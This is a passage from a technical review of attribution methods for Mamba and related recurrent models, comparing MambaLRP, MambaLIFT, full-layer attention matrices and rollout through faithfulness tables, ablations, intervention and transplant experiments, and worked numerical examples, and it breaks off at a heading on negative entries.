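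Conservation means that the scores add up to the model's output, so a reader can treat them as parts of one total in the same units. More than one way of dividing that total satisfies conservation. For example, crediting each token with the change in the state also conserves the output. Freezing the selection parameters is therefore one way to restore conservation, and it gives selection no share of the total.

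The method did well in practice. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned three Mamba language models on four text-classification datasets and used an existing vision Mamba for images. In their perturbation test, they masked the input in ten steps, once starting with the least relevant parts and once with the most relevant, and recorded the score of the predicted class. The faithfulness score is the area between the two curves, and a random ranking scores about zero. The table gives the scores for four of the 13 combinations of model and dataset.

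| Method | Film reviews, 130M | Medical biographies, 2.8B | Emotions in tweets, 1.4B | ImageNet, Vim-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.078 | −1.434 | −0.409 | −0.018 |
| Rollout of implicit matrices | 0.657 | 2.241 | 1.483 | 2.427 |
| Class-specific maps of Ali and colleagues | 1.190 | 5.326 | 4.706 | 2.676 |
| Relevance propagation without Mamba rules | 0.877 | 5.305 | 5.199 | 2.548 |
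| MambaLRP | 1.978 | 7.083 | 5.397 | 4.715 |

MambaLRP came first in all 13, though its lead on the tweets was small. For the language models, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wrote their own versions of the two methods based on implicit matrices, because no code for them existed.

They also removed their rules one at a time. Without the rule for the scan, the score fell from 1.978 to 0.577 on film reviews and from 4.715 to 0.144 on ImageNet. The other changes lowered the scores less. Removing the gate rule gave 1.721 on film reviews and 4.022 on ImageNet, removing the rule for the SiLU activation gave 1.943 and 4.618, and replacing the even split at the gate with a constant gate gave 1.577 and 3.592.

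The model recomputes every coefficient for the masked input, yet the method that ignores selection predicts the effect of masking far better than one that differentiates through it. This is likely because masking changes the input a lot, while a derivative describes only tiny changes, and gradients in deep networks are noisy. The result shows that contributions rank parts of the input well enough to predict what masking them in bulk will do. Selection may still have a large effect, since the ablation compared freezing the coefficients only with the raw derivative. A method that attributes the finite effect of selection to parts of the input might do better than either.

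Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used MambaLRP to ask whether Mamba uses distant text. They gave the 130-million-parameter model 127 documents of up to 8,192 tokens and had it generate ten more tokens for each. Most of the relevance fell on the last few tokens, but some was spread throughout the document. In one case the model produced the year 1972, and the map highlighted earlier dates in the text. They conclude that the model can retrieve information over long distances. The map is evidence that values from those positions reached the output, but changing the earlier dates would test more directly whether the answer depended on them.

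In a second experiment, the researchers hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences, at eleven depths and three context lengths. For an instruction-tuned model with 2.8 billion parameters, the most relevant tokens were where the passkey was. This is stronger evidence because the researchers knew in advance where the answer was.

### MambaLIFT: giving selection its own share

In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) instead include the selection parameters among the factors that explain the output. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It studies VMamba, an image classifier that scans each picture in four directions.

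MambaLIFT builds on an older method called DeepLIFT, which explains the difference between the model's score on an input and its score on a chosen reference input, such as a blank image. Each internal quantity has a value for each input, and DeepLIFT passes the difference in scores backward through the changes in these values.

A product needs a rule for dividing the change between its factors. Suppose a goes from a₀ to a₀ + p, and b goes from b₀ to b₀ + q. The product changes by

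b₀p + a₀q + pq

The first term clearly belongs to a and the second to b. The last exists only because both changed, and MambaLIFT gives half of it to each. It applies this two-factor rule to the decay times the old state. Writing into the state multiplies three factors: the step size, B and the input. If the third factor c goes from c₀ to c₀ + r, then the share of a is

b₀c₀p + ½c₀pq + ½b₀pr + ⅓pqr

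The shares of b and c follow the same pattern. Both rules match the Shapley value from game theory, which is calculated by changing the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds. This holds for each product alone, but Kakati and Puhan point out that the explanation of the whole network is not a Shapley value.

In the three-token example, changing the reference input (3, 0, 1) to the actual input (3, 1, 1) lowers the output by 0.215. The rules attribute +0.270 to the value of token 2 and −0.485 to selection, which acts through the token's step size. The selection share combines +0.083 for writing token 2 more strongly and −0.568 for erasing more of token 1. The frozen matrix cannot represent the negative selection share.

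With three zeros as the reference instead, the output changes from 0 to 2.543. Tokens 1, 2 and 3 are assigned 1.758, 0 and 0.785 of this change, compared with contributions of 1.230, 0 and 1.313. Token 3 is assigned less than its contribution because the rules assign it half of the loss that its stronger decay caused. Token 2 is still assigned 0 because its input equals the reference, even though deleting it would nearly double token 1's term in the final output. An explanation relative to a reference describes the effect of replacing a token with that reference, not the effect of deleting it.

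### MambaLIFT against MambaLRP

Kakati and Puhan compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that they had not used for tuning. They ranked the pixels, replaced them step by step and measured the area between the two curves, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had done. They replaced the pixels with the average colour in the main test and with a blurred version of the picture in a second test.

| Replacement | Model | MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP | Verdict |
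|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | VMamba-T | 0.284 (4.160 against 3.876) | better |
| Average colour | VMamba-B | 0.095 (3.810 against 3.716) | better |
| Blur | VMamba-T | 95% interval 0.003 to 0.118 | no worse |
| Blur | VMamba-B | 95% interval −0.029 to 0.087 | equivalent |

The leads are about 7% and 3% when removed pixels are replaced with the average colour, and they nearly vanish when the pixels are blurred instead. The result of the test therefore depends on how a pixel is removed, just as the result in the small example depends on how a token is removed.

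Even the 7% may not come from the treatment of selection, because the two methods differ in other ways. On the separate tuning set, MambaLIFT scored at most 3.831 with the average colour as its reference, slightly below MambaLRP's best of 3.848. It scored 4.098 when it averaged its explanations over four references of random noise. The rule for convolutions affected the score much more. With the average-colour reference, changing one parameter of that rule from 0 to 0.15 raised MambaLIFT's score from 2.045 to 3.753.

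MambaLIFT gets the better score but is slower. On the smaller model, it took 3.2 seconds per image at best, compared with 0.056 seconds for MambaLRP, partly because MambaLIFT does its backward calculation in double precision.

At 138 checkpoints inside the smaller model, MambaLIFT's shares added up to the difference in scores with a relative error of at most 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. On the same model, MambaLRP's totals differed from the class score by a median of 31%. Kakati and Puhan warn against comparing these figures directly, because the methods divide up different quantities. VMamba also has constant terms, such as biases, that absorb relevance in MambaLRP but cancel when MambaLIFT subtracts the reference.

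Their further tests show how little exact totals settle:

- **A planted bug.** They introduced an error into one derivative on purpose. The totals still added up, and only a separate check against the gradient revealed the mistake.
- **Other ways to divide the products.** Giving each shared term to whichever factor changes last also preserves the total. The resulting maps had rank correlations of only 0.83 and 0.85 with the original map.
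- **Other references.** Every reference gave exact totals. Compared with the map for the average colour, however, the map for a black reference had a rank correlation of 0.11, and the map for a white one 0.22.

### When exact shares fail to predict interventions

Kakati and Puhan then tested whether a mechanism's share predicts the effect of intervening on it. In each of the smaller model's 14 blocks, they replaced one mechanism with its reference value, kept the computation's other inputs unchanged, and recorded the change in the class score. They did this for the three selection parameters together and separately, for the input that enters the state, and for the skip term that passes the input straight to the output. They also reverted the whole scan branch at once.

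A separate intervention on memory replaced the previous state at every step with the previous state from the reference run, so a difference between the two images could affect the output at the step where it entered but not at later steps.

The table gives the rank correlation between shares and measured effects for three kinds of reference. A value of 1 would mean that the shares and the effects have exactly the same ranking.

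| Mechanism | Blur | Average colour | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input entering the state | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Whole scan branch | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Skip term | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Selection (Δ, B and C together) | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Only the step size Δ | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Only C | −0.04 | −0.22 | −0.16 |
| Only B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Memory | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.11 |

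The share of selection, which MambaLIFT was built to measure, had almost no relation to the effect of changing selection. The correlation was highest for the input entering the state, but it was still below 0.4.

They also blocked memory in all blocks at once, on 250 images. With noise references, the score rose by 29% of the difference in scores, though one might expect it to fall by about 30%, which was memory's share of that difference. With the average colour as reference, the score rose by 25% and memory's share was 10%. The score fell only with blurred references, by 15%, when memory's share was 56%.

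The shares match the effects when the changes are tiny, agreeing to within 0.14% for a reference almost identical to the input. The mismatches come from large changes, where the mechanisms interact, as the three-token example shows. In that example, the input changes from (3, 0, 1) to (3, 1, 1), and the last column gives the final output minus the output after reverting one part.

| Part of token 2's change | Share under MambaLIFT | Effect of reverting it alone |
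|---|---|---|
| Value | +0.270 | +0.353 |
| Selection | −0.485 | −0.402 |

The shares add up to the true change of −0.215, while the effects add up to about −0.05. The stronger write requires both a larger value and a larger step size, so reverting either one removes their whole joint effect, and the sum of the effects counts it twice. Reverting selection alone gives an output of 2.730, the same as the frozen map's prediction for the new input. In VMamba, the effect of reverting the whole scan branch differed from the sum of the separate interventions' effects by 0.54 to 0.93, compared with an average difference in class scores of 8.94.

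Part of the mismatch may come from the interventions. Processing a photograph's content with step sizes from a noise image puts the network in a state that does not occur in normal use, and later blocks may react in unusual ways. The interventions also replaced internal quantities rather than pixels, so they do not contradict the masking test, in which MambaLIFT's ranking of pixels did far better than chance. However, they show that a mechanism's share cannot be read as the effect of removing it. Kakati and Puhan draw the same conclusion and state that their decomposition does not establish "causal validity".

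Both VMamba models are simpler than a standard Mamba layer because their state has one number per channel, as in the three-token example, and they have no output gate. Kakati and Puhan leave larger states and gated versions for future work, so their results do not show how to divide credit between the scan and a gate that multiplies its output.

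## Gates and activations outside the scan

VMamba has no output gate, but a standard Mamba layer multiplies the scan's output by one. It also transforms the scan's input before the recurrence starts. The scan-only matrix α covers neither step. Write p for one channel's sequence after the layer's input projection. A first-generation layer then computes

u = Conv(p), x = SiLU(u), y = αx, o = z ⊙ y

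where x is the scan's input, y is its output and ⊙ multiplies position by position. The gate is z = SiLU(v), where v is a separate projection of the same token vectors. The gate at a token therefore depends on that token's vector and on no other.

Trędowicz and colleagues measured how much the convolution mixes neighbouring tokens in the small VideoMamba, whose filters span four positions. In the first block, 63% of the filter's weight falls on the current token. Averaged over all 24 blocks, only 32% does, and the filter's centre lies 1.16 patches before the current token in the scan. A heat map of α therefore places evidence, on average, more than one patch away from its source.

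### The full-layer matrix

Zimerman, Ali and Wolf fold these steps into one matrix by rewriting each as a multiplication. They published the derivation at the ICLR conference in 2025, and it takes four steps for each channel:

1. Multiplying y by the gate position by position is the same as multiplying it by a matrix W′ with z_1, …, z_L on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
2. The scan is already a matrix, α.
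3. Since SiLU(u) = sigmoid(u) · u, the activation is a diagonal matrix Z, with sigmoid(u_1), …, sigmoid(u_L) on its diagonal, times u.
4. A convolution is multiplication by a matrix M whose rows are shifted copies of the filter.

Substituting one into the next gives

o = W′ α Z M p = H p

M is the only constant among the four factors, since training fixes the filter. The layer recomputes W′, α and Z for every input. Written out, with f_m as the filter's weight for the token m places back, an entry of the full-layer matrix is

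H_{i,j} = z_i · Σ_k α_{i,k} · sigmoid(u_k) · f_{k−j}

where k runs over the scan positions that the filter lets token j reach. With a filter that spans two tokens, token 1 reaches output 3 through scan positions 1 and 2, and H_{3,1} adds the two routes.

Within one channel, the gate z_i multiplies every entry of row i by the same number, so it cannot change how the input tokens rank by magnitude, though a negative gate flips all their signs. The gate can change the ranking when the channels are averaged. Suppose the row for output 3 is (0.410, 0.186, 1.313) in one channel, as in the three-token example, and (1.6, 0.2, 0.1) in another. The plain average puts token 1 first, at 1.005 against 0.707 for token 3. If the gates are 2 and 0.1, the second channel contributes little, and the average becomes (0.490, 0.196, 1.318), which puts token 3 first.

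Mamba-2 normalises the result after the gate. It divides the channels of each head by a number σ that measures their typical size at that token. Zimerman and colleagues put the values 1/σ on the diagonal of another matrix N, so that

H = N W′ α Z M

They compare this scaling of rows with the softmax in a transformer. Freezing N hides another response to the input. If every gated value in a head doubled, σ would double too and the output would stay the same, but a matrix with N frozen would give twice the output.

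The full-layer matrix H omits parts of the layer. Its derivation drops the biases, including the constant b that the convolution adds. With b restored, the output is Hp + W′αZb, where the second term depends on the input but does not belong to any token. Pitorro and Treviso assign b to one position of the filter. They also keep the learned multiple of the scan's input that the code adds to the scan's output. H leaves out the input and output projections too, which mix channels but not tokens.

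### Griffin and RWKV

The same construction works for other recurrent language models. Griffin alternates attention with recurrent blocks, and its recurrence has an input-dependent decay a_t and an input gate i_t:

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + √(1 − a_t²) · i_t x_t

Unrolling Griffin's recurrence gives the entry (a_{j+1} ⋯ a_i) · √(1 − a_j²) · i_j, which has the same structure as Mamba's. Griffin has a convolution and an output gate but no activation between the convolution and the recurrence, so the activation factor Z is absent.

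RWKV replaces the scan with a weighted average of past values. To compute the weights, it takes a learned score for each earlier token, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance, exponentiates the result, and divides by the total for the row. Each row therefore sums to one, as under softmax, and a token weakens the others by raising the total rather than by erasing a state. Zimerman and colleagues use a formula with a fixed decay rate and skip the step in which RWKV mixes each token with the previous one, so M disappears from their version.

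| Model | Full-layer matrix | Function that produces the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | W′ α Z M | SiLU |
| Mamba-2 | N W′ α Z M | SiLU |
| Griffin (recurrent blocks) | W′ α M | GELU |
| RWKV | W′ α | Sigmoid |

In each row of the table, α stands for that model's recurrence. GELU is a smooth function similar to SiLU. All four matrices contain an output gate fixed at the value it took on one input.

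### Scan-only and full-layer maps compared

Zimerman and colleagues tested whether the larger matrix gives better explanations. For images, they used the small vision Mamba and the ImageNet validation set. They built three kinds of map from each matrix: the raw weights, the product of the matrices across layers (rollout), and the class-specific maps that Ali and colleagues introduced. In a perturbation test, they masked 10% to 90% of the pixels, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measured the area under the model's accuracy curve.

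| Map | Most relevant first, scan-only | Most relevant first, full-layer | Least relevant first, scan-only | Least relevant first, full-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 17.3 | 13.3 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| Class-specific | 16.6 | 11.4 | 39.6 | 51.3 |

Lower scores are better in the columns where the most relevant pixels are masked first, and higher scores are better in the other two. The full-layer matrix scores better in all six comparisons by a clear margin. Each pair uses the same model, so the gain comes from the map. The full-layer maps also score better than the corresponding maps for a vision transformer, but that comparison depends on both the quality of the map and how well each model handles masked images.

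The gains in language were smaller. Zimerman and colleagues tested pretrained Mamba models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. In one test they added words in order of relevance, and the score rose from 0.915 to 0.934 for the smaller model and from 0.918 to 0.939 for the larger. In the other they removed the least relevant words first and measured how much the output changed. This error fell from 1.765 to 1.588 for the smaller model and from 1.239 to 1.082 for the larger.

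The caption for these results is probably a slip, because it reverses the directions given by both the arrows in the table and the description of the tests. If the caption were right, the full-layer matrix would do worse in all four comparisons. The full-layer matrix also did better in a further test on film reviews, which the paper shows only as curves. For RWKV on the same reviews, leaving the gate out of the matrix made the maps worse.

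Full-layer maps have also been tested with AMPLIFY, an existing method that finds the words an explanation ranks highest and adds them to the prompt as hints. Replacing scan-only maps with full-layer maps raised accuracy by an average of 1.2 percentage points over six combinations of model and task, though one showed no gain. This suggests that the words are useful hints, but it doesn't establish whether the model relied on them.

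Zimerman and colleagues tested which factors help by dropping them from the matrix one at a time and comparing the resulting maps with outlines of the objects in ImageNet pictures. The table gives the percentage of pixels that each map correctly assigns to object or background, and the mean overlap between the map and the true regions.

| Matrix | Pixel accuracy | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Full layer | 79.60 | 62.51 |
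| Without the activation | 79.32 | 62.41 |
| Without the gate | 75.11 | 55.78 |
| Without the convolution | 70.01 | 50.64 |
| Scan only | 72.39 | 53.19 |
| Without the scan | 42.99 | 26.01 |

The drop without the scan is unsurprising, because the remaining factors connect each token only to its near neighbours. Adding the convolution and activation to the scan raises pixel accuracy by 2.7 points, adding the gate and activation lowers it by 2.4, and adding all three raises it by 7.2. The gate therefore helps only in combination with the convolution, and the paper does not discuss why. Without the convolution, the gate may sharpen a map that still assigns evidence to the wrong patch, but the paper does not test this.

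Small differences in the table may not be reliable. The method of Ali and colleagues, which also uses only the scan, scores 74.72 on the same measure elsewhere in the paper, 2.3 points above the table's scan-only row.

The model ran unchanged throughout the ablation, and the results show which factors make a map look more like the object. A classifier may rely on only part of the object or on things outside it, so MambaLRP's lower segmentation score (71.19, against 79.60 for the full-layer map) does not show that it is less faithful. Zimerman and colleagues did not include MambaLRP in their masking tests, and in the tests of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues it easily beat the scan-only maps.

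### Reproducing one output

Multiplying the full-layer matrix H by the input gives the layer's output, apart from the omitted constants, so one could argue that H describes what the layer does. Zimerman and colleagues make a slightly weaker claim. They aim for the most accurate attention representation possible, and they take their results to show that H reflects the model's behaviour better than α does.

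The premise is weak because any output can be reproduced by some matrix. A gate of 0.731 on the last token of the three-token example reduces that token's output from 2.543 to 1.859. The row (0.620, 0, 0) reproduces this output from the inputs (3, 0, 1), up to rounding, but ignores token 3. H is better than this invented row because its factors come from the layer's own computation, so each entry follows a path that values took through the layer. This supports reading H as a record of contributions on one input.

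The identity o(p) = H(p) p is exact, but it does not justify using H(p) to predict the response to another input p′, for which the layer computes H(p′) p′. Nor is H the derivative of the layer, as the activation alone shows. At u = −2, the factor in Z is sigmoid(−2) = 0.119, but the slope of SiLU is −0.091. A small increase in u therefore lowers the scan's input, while holding the matrix fixed would imply that it raises it.

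The gate adds its own error. The three-token example can show this if the gate is computed from the scan's input, z_3 = SiLU(x_3). A real layer computes the gate from a separate projection, but the gate still depends on the token. Suppose x_3 rises from 1 to 2.

| What the layer recomputes | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen matrix) | 2.819 |
| The scan's coefficients, with the gate held | 3.508 |
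| The scan's coefficients and the gate | 8.454 |

The output was 1.859 before the change. The frozen matrix predicts an increase of 0.960, but the true increase is 6.595. Most of the gap appears only when the gate is allowed to respond. The gate rises from 0.731 to 1.762 and multiplies everything in the state, including the contribution from token 1.

When applied to this product, Kakati and Puhan's two-factor rule attributes 3.783 of the increase to the gate and 2.812 to the scan. H has no separate term for the gate's share because it treats the gate as part of the weight.

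Within a single layer, this missing dependence concerns only the diagonal, because the gate at position i depends only on token i. By the middle layers of a deep network, however, token i's vector contains information that earlier layers brought from other positions, so a distant word can change the output by changing the gate at i. The full-layer matrix of a middle layer shows only the gate's final value. That value is included in every entry of row i, so it looks like a property of the links to earlier tokens.

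There is some evidence that holding the gate constant, as H does, matters in practice. MambaLRP's faithfulness scores fell when Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this. Their test used relevance propagation rather than H, so it shows that the assumption can reduce faithfulness but doesn't measure how much it affects full-layer maps.

### Transplanting the gate between clips

Trędowicz and colleagues tested the gate by intervention. Their method, READ, also treats the gate as a fixed multiplier, and they wanted to know how much this leaves unexplained. They ran VideoMamba on one video clip, B, and replaced chosen quantities with their values from another clip, A. If the model's prediction changed to A's class, the replaced quantities were enough to determine the prediction.

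The experiment used 40 pairs of clips from Something-Something v2, whose classes are ways of handling objects, and 40 from Kinetics-400, whose classes are human actions. Two checks confirmed that the procedure worked. Transplanting every quantity from a clip into itself reproduced the class scores to about one part in a million, and transplanting nothing gave exactly B's scores.

| Taken from clip A | Prediction is A's, Something-Something v2 | Prediction is A's, Kinetics-400 | Correlation with B's scores |
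|---|---|---|---|
| Δ, B, C and gate | 92% | 92% | 0.11 / 0.06 |
| Gate only | 88% | 92% | 0.12 / 0.07 |
| Δ and gate | 92% | 98% | 0.12 / 0.06 |
| Δ, B and C | 2% | 0% | 0.26 / 0.32 |
| Δ only | 2% | 0% | 0.35 / 0.37 |
| B and C | 0% | 0% | 0.76 / 0.77 |
| Nothing | 2% | 2% | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The last column gives the two datasets in the same order. With 40 pairs, 2% is one pair, and 88% and 92% differ by two pairs.

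The gate alone carries the prediction almost as well as all four quantities together, while the selection parameters without the gate carry almost none of it. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the part of the block outside the scan determines the prediction. They present the experiment as a check on READ's treatment of the gate, not as a finding about Mamba in general, and note that it covers few pairs, one architecture and only the predicted class, not the attribution map. For their purpose, they consider it enough that READ includes the gate's value.

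Including the value is not the same as explaining it, however, because READ gives no credit to whatever set the gate.

The transplanted gate also contains information about clip A, because the model computes it from A's token vectors in every channel. If the transplant covered every block and token, as the description suggests, the small VideoMamba would receive about 58 million numbers derived from A. In the last blocks, the class token's gate is computed from a vector that already holds most of A's answer, so copying the gate into B's run partly copies the answer. The gate moves no information between tokens, so anything the class token's gate reflects about A's patches must have arrived through the scans and convolutions of earlier blocks. The experiment shows that the gate is sufficient to carry the class at the point of transplant, but not that the gate, rather than the scan, extracted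 the evidence.

This objection is limited because Δ, B and C also come from A's token vectors. Δ has one value per channel at every token, just like the gate, but transplanting it hardly ever produced A's class. The contrast therefore reflects a real difference in function. The gate multiplies the values that go on to the classifier, while Δ controls how long values stay in the state.

The selection parameters still matter to the prediction. Replacing Δ, B and C with their values from input A lowered the correlation with input B's scores from 1.00 to about 0.3. The model lost most of its answer for input B without gaining the answer for input A, so a measure that counts only transfers to input A misses this damage.

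In the top row of the table, transplanting all four quantities fixes α and W′ at their values from clip A. M is constant, so only Z still depends on clip B, and the run comes close to applying A's full-layer matrices to B's video. The output gives A's class in 37 of 40 pairs on each dataset, and its correlation with B's scores is no higher than that between two unrelated clips. If H described the layer for inputs in general, the output would resemble B's scores. The matrices contain most of what decides the class, so a map that uses them as fixed weights leaves most of the decision unexplained.

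In a cleaner transplant experiment on language models, the step size was decisive. *Beyond State Capacity* describes tests on two Mamba-2 models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each prompt names a person, then lists a phonebook of invented entries, and the model must return that person's ten-digit number. The prompts come in two versions, with and without the word "target" before the right entry. Adding the word more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

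The researchers then ran the unmarked prompt with Δ replaced by its values from the marked prompt, only at the ten digits of the right number. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked prompt, and the reverse swap lowered it to the level of the unmarked one. Multiplying Δ at the same digits by a constant could bring accuracy close to perfect or close to zero. The researchers call Δ the "selection gate", but it is the step size inside the scan, not the output gate z.

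Both prompts contain the same number, so transplanting Δ could not introduce an answer that the other prompt lacked. It could only change how strongly the model wrote the digits into its state and how much of the earlier state it kept. This makes the phonebook result easier to interpret than the video one, though it concerns a synthetic lookup task. The researchers did not transplant the output gate separately, but they did transplant the whole token representation, from which the layer computes the output gate, Δ, B and C. Accuracy then followed nearly the same pattern across layers as with Δ alone, so the other quantities seem to have added little at those tokens.

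## Combining layers by rollout

A full-layer matrix connects positions within a single layer. The small VideoMamba has 24 layers, and after the first few, each position's vector contains information from other positions. Tracing the model's answer back to the input tokens therefore requires combining the matrices of all layers. Ali and colleagues did this with rollout, a method that Abnar and Zuidema (2020) designed for transformers in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*.

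### Rollout in transformers

Abnar and Zuidema noticed that in a six-layer transformer the raw attention weights formed distinct patterns only in the first layers and were almost uniform above the third. By then each vector blends many tokens, so the weight on position 5 no longer shows how much weight word 5 itself receives, which is what they wanted to measure.

They treat the network as a graph. Each position at each layer is a node, and an attention weight is the share of information that passes along the edge between two nodes. The residual connection adds an edge from each position to itself. Since a layer with attention matrix W turns its input V into V + WV = (W + I)V, they add the identity matrix I and halve the result so that each row still sums to one:

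A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

When a layer has several attention heads, rollout averages them to get W. The amount of information that travels along one path is the product of the weights on its edges, and the total from an input token to a final position is the sum over all paths between them. Multiplying the layers' matrices computes exactly this sum, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows with a three-token graph.

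In a two-layer example with two tokens, token 1 attends only to itself, and token 2 puts 0.6 of its attention on token 1 in the first layer and 0.2 in the second. Rollout averages each attention matrix with the identity to account for the residual connection, which reduces these weights to 0.3 and 0.1. Information can pass from token 1 to token 2 in the second layer, with weight 0.1 × 1, or in the first, with weight 0.9 × 0.3. Rollout adds the two and gives token 1 a weight of 0.37, compared with 0.2 in the last layer's attention.

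Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a transformer they trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word symbol and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, which measures counterfactual dependence. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with these changes in the last layer was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. For a larger model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, they compared the maps with input gradients instead, and both correlations were low, at 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

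*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises these tests because every reference score came from the network under study. This matters less when the question is influence, since outside labels would mainly test whether the maps agree with people. A more serious limit, which Abnar and Zuidema state themselves, is that they tested only models in which every token attends to the whole input. They expect rollout to favour the first tokens in a model that hides later ones, and they advise correcting for this before using rollout there. The formula of Ali and colleagues contains no such correction, though Mamba's decay acts against this bias.

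Rollout can also produce maps that hardly depend on the text. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) plotted rollout maps for six transformer language models and found that the weight was concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and that maps of different sentences were hard to tell apart.

### The Mamba version

For each layer, Ali and colleagues average the scan-only matrices over all channels, add the identity and multiply the results. With ᾱ for the average and Λ layers, the map is

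ρ = (I + ᾱ_Λ) ⋯ (I + ᾱ_2)(I + ᾱ_1)

Their own formula lists the layers from first to last but does not specify the order of multiplication. The last layer must be on the left for each row of ρ to correspond to an output token. For an image classifier, they take the class token's row, arrange its entries as a grid of patches and enlarge the grid to the size of the picture.

The version for Mamba drops the factor of one half. In a transformer this would change only the overall scale, because every row of W sums to one. Mamba's rows have no fixed sum, so the balance between ᾱ and I depends on how large the entries of ᾱ are.

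Rollout is exact with one channel, no normalisation and frozen coefficients, as the three-token example illustrates. Suppose a second layer with the same constants follows the first, and each layer adds its output to the residual stream. The first layer turns (3, 0, 1) into (12.146, 4.573, 3.543), and after the second layer the last position holds 16.829. The last row of the rollout matrix is (2.085, 1.070, 10.575). Multiplying it by the inputs gives contributions of 6.254, 0 and 10.575, which add up to the same 16.829.

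Real models have hundreds of channels and normalise their vectors. To read ρ as a map of influence in such a model, one has to accept several premises:

- Each layer mixes positions linearly.
- One number per pair of tokens can stand for all channels.
- Channels stay separate from one layer to the next.
- The skip path, which carries the residual stream past a layer, and the layer's output weigh the same.
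- Entries are non-negative amounts.
- An earlier token affects later layers only through the values it passes on, and never through the weights that those layers compute.

Linearity holds once every input-dependent quantity is frozen and the matrix covers the whole layer. The scan-only matrices cover just part of it, and Zimerman and colleagues later replaced them with full-layer ones. In transformers, rollout also omits the feed-forward blocks and normalisation, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" only for the propagation that the rollout matrix encodes, not for what happens to the hidden states. A first-generation Mamba model has no separate feed-forward blocks, so freezing the coefficients and the normalisation makes the whole network linear, apart from constant terms.

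### Averaging over channels

In a model with two tokens and two channels, let token 1 be (3, 2) and token 2 be (1, 1). A single layer passes token 1 to position 2 with weight +1 in the first channel and −1 in the second, and adds the result to token 2's vector, which becomes (4, −1). A classifier that subtracts the second channel from the first at position 2 gets 5, all of it from token 1, since token 2's original vector gives 1 − 1 = 0. But the weights +1 and −1 average to 0 across channels, so the averaged matrix is zero, rollout reduces to the identity, and the map gives all the weight to token 2.

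The class-specific maps of Ali and colleagues fail on the same example because they multiply averaged weights by averaged gradients. The transformer method they adapted multiplies each head's relevance scores by that head's gradients before averaging. The classifier's gradients here are +1 and −1, the same as the weights. Multiplying first gives 1 in both channels, which averages to 1, whereas averaging first gives 0 × 0 = 0.

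Averaging over channels can mislead even when no weight is negative. Suppose the first layer passes token 1 to position 2 with weights (2, 0) in two channels, and the second layer passes position 2 to position 3 with weights (0, 2). Both averages are 1, so rollout gives the path a weight of 1. If the channels stay separate, nothing reaches position 3, because the second layer does not forward the channel that carries the signal. If the projections between the two scans swap the channels, the signal arrives with weight 4. Every Mamba layer has learned projections that mix channels before and after the scan, and the averaged matrices leave them out.

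Channels also differ greatly in how much they matter. Trędowicz and colleagues found that a few channels in a block carry most of the weight behind a VideoMamba class score, and that which channels these are depends on the direction used to read the output. When they switched from the classifier's own weights to their averaged gradient, 19% of the 96 channels that READ keeps per block changed.

In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Ali and colleagues tested other ways of merging channels in rollout by comparing the resulting maps with outlines of the objects in ImageNet pictures. Average precision, in the third column, measures how well a map ranks object pixels above background pixels.

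| Merging rule | Pixel accuracy | Average precision | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 71.01 | 80.78 | 51.51 |
| Maximum | 69.96 | 79.41 | 48.73 |
| Minimum | 63.02 | 66.31 | 34.71 |
| Product of all channels | 74.04 | 74.16 | 50.46 |

They conclude that the mean performs about as well as the alternatives. The product has the highest pixel accuracy, although it makes little sense as a measure of flow, because a zero in any one channel makes the combined link zero. This suggests that the test is not sensitive enough to show which rule best describes the model.

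### The weight of the skip path

Trędowicz and colleagues measured how far each VideoMamba block moves the residual stream at the class token. The median block moves it by 23.8% of its length, and the first block by 97%. Weighting the skip path and the layer output equally is therefore about right for the first block but far off for a typical one.

The error compounds with depth. Under the half-and-half rule, a route that takes the skip path through all 24 blocks keeps 0.5²⁴ of its weight, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If we split each layer in the proportion 1 to 0.238, the route keeps about 0.006, which is 100,000 times more. The calculation is rough, because vector lengths are not shares of information and blocks differ, but it shows how much the map depends on the split, which nobody measured for this model.

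In the Mamba version, the split depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose we double the map that produces C in every layer, double the learned multiple of x_t that the code adds to the scan's output, and halve the layer's output projection. The network computes the same function as before, but every entry of its scan-only matrices doubles. Over two layers, a route that crosses between positions once and takes the skip path once now has twice the weight in rollout, while a route that crosses twice has four times the weight. If one patch reaches the class token by a route that crosses once, with weight 0.3, and another by a route that crosses twice, with weight 0.2, the first patch ranks higher before the change (0.3 against 0.2) and lower after it (0.6 against 0.8). The full-layer matrix of a first-generation layer has the same defect, because it also omits the output projection.

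Length is an imperfect guide to effect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) examined an image model that combines Mamba and attention blocks. The model's residual stream was several times more sensitive to perturbation at the attention blocks than at the Mamba blocks, regardless of the perturbation's content. The two kinds of block sit at different depths, so the experiment could not separate the effect of block type from that of depth. Either way, giving the identity matrix the same weight in every layer would misdescribe such a model.

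### Negative entries

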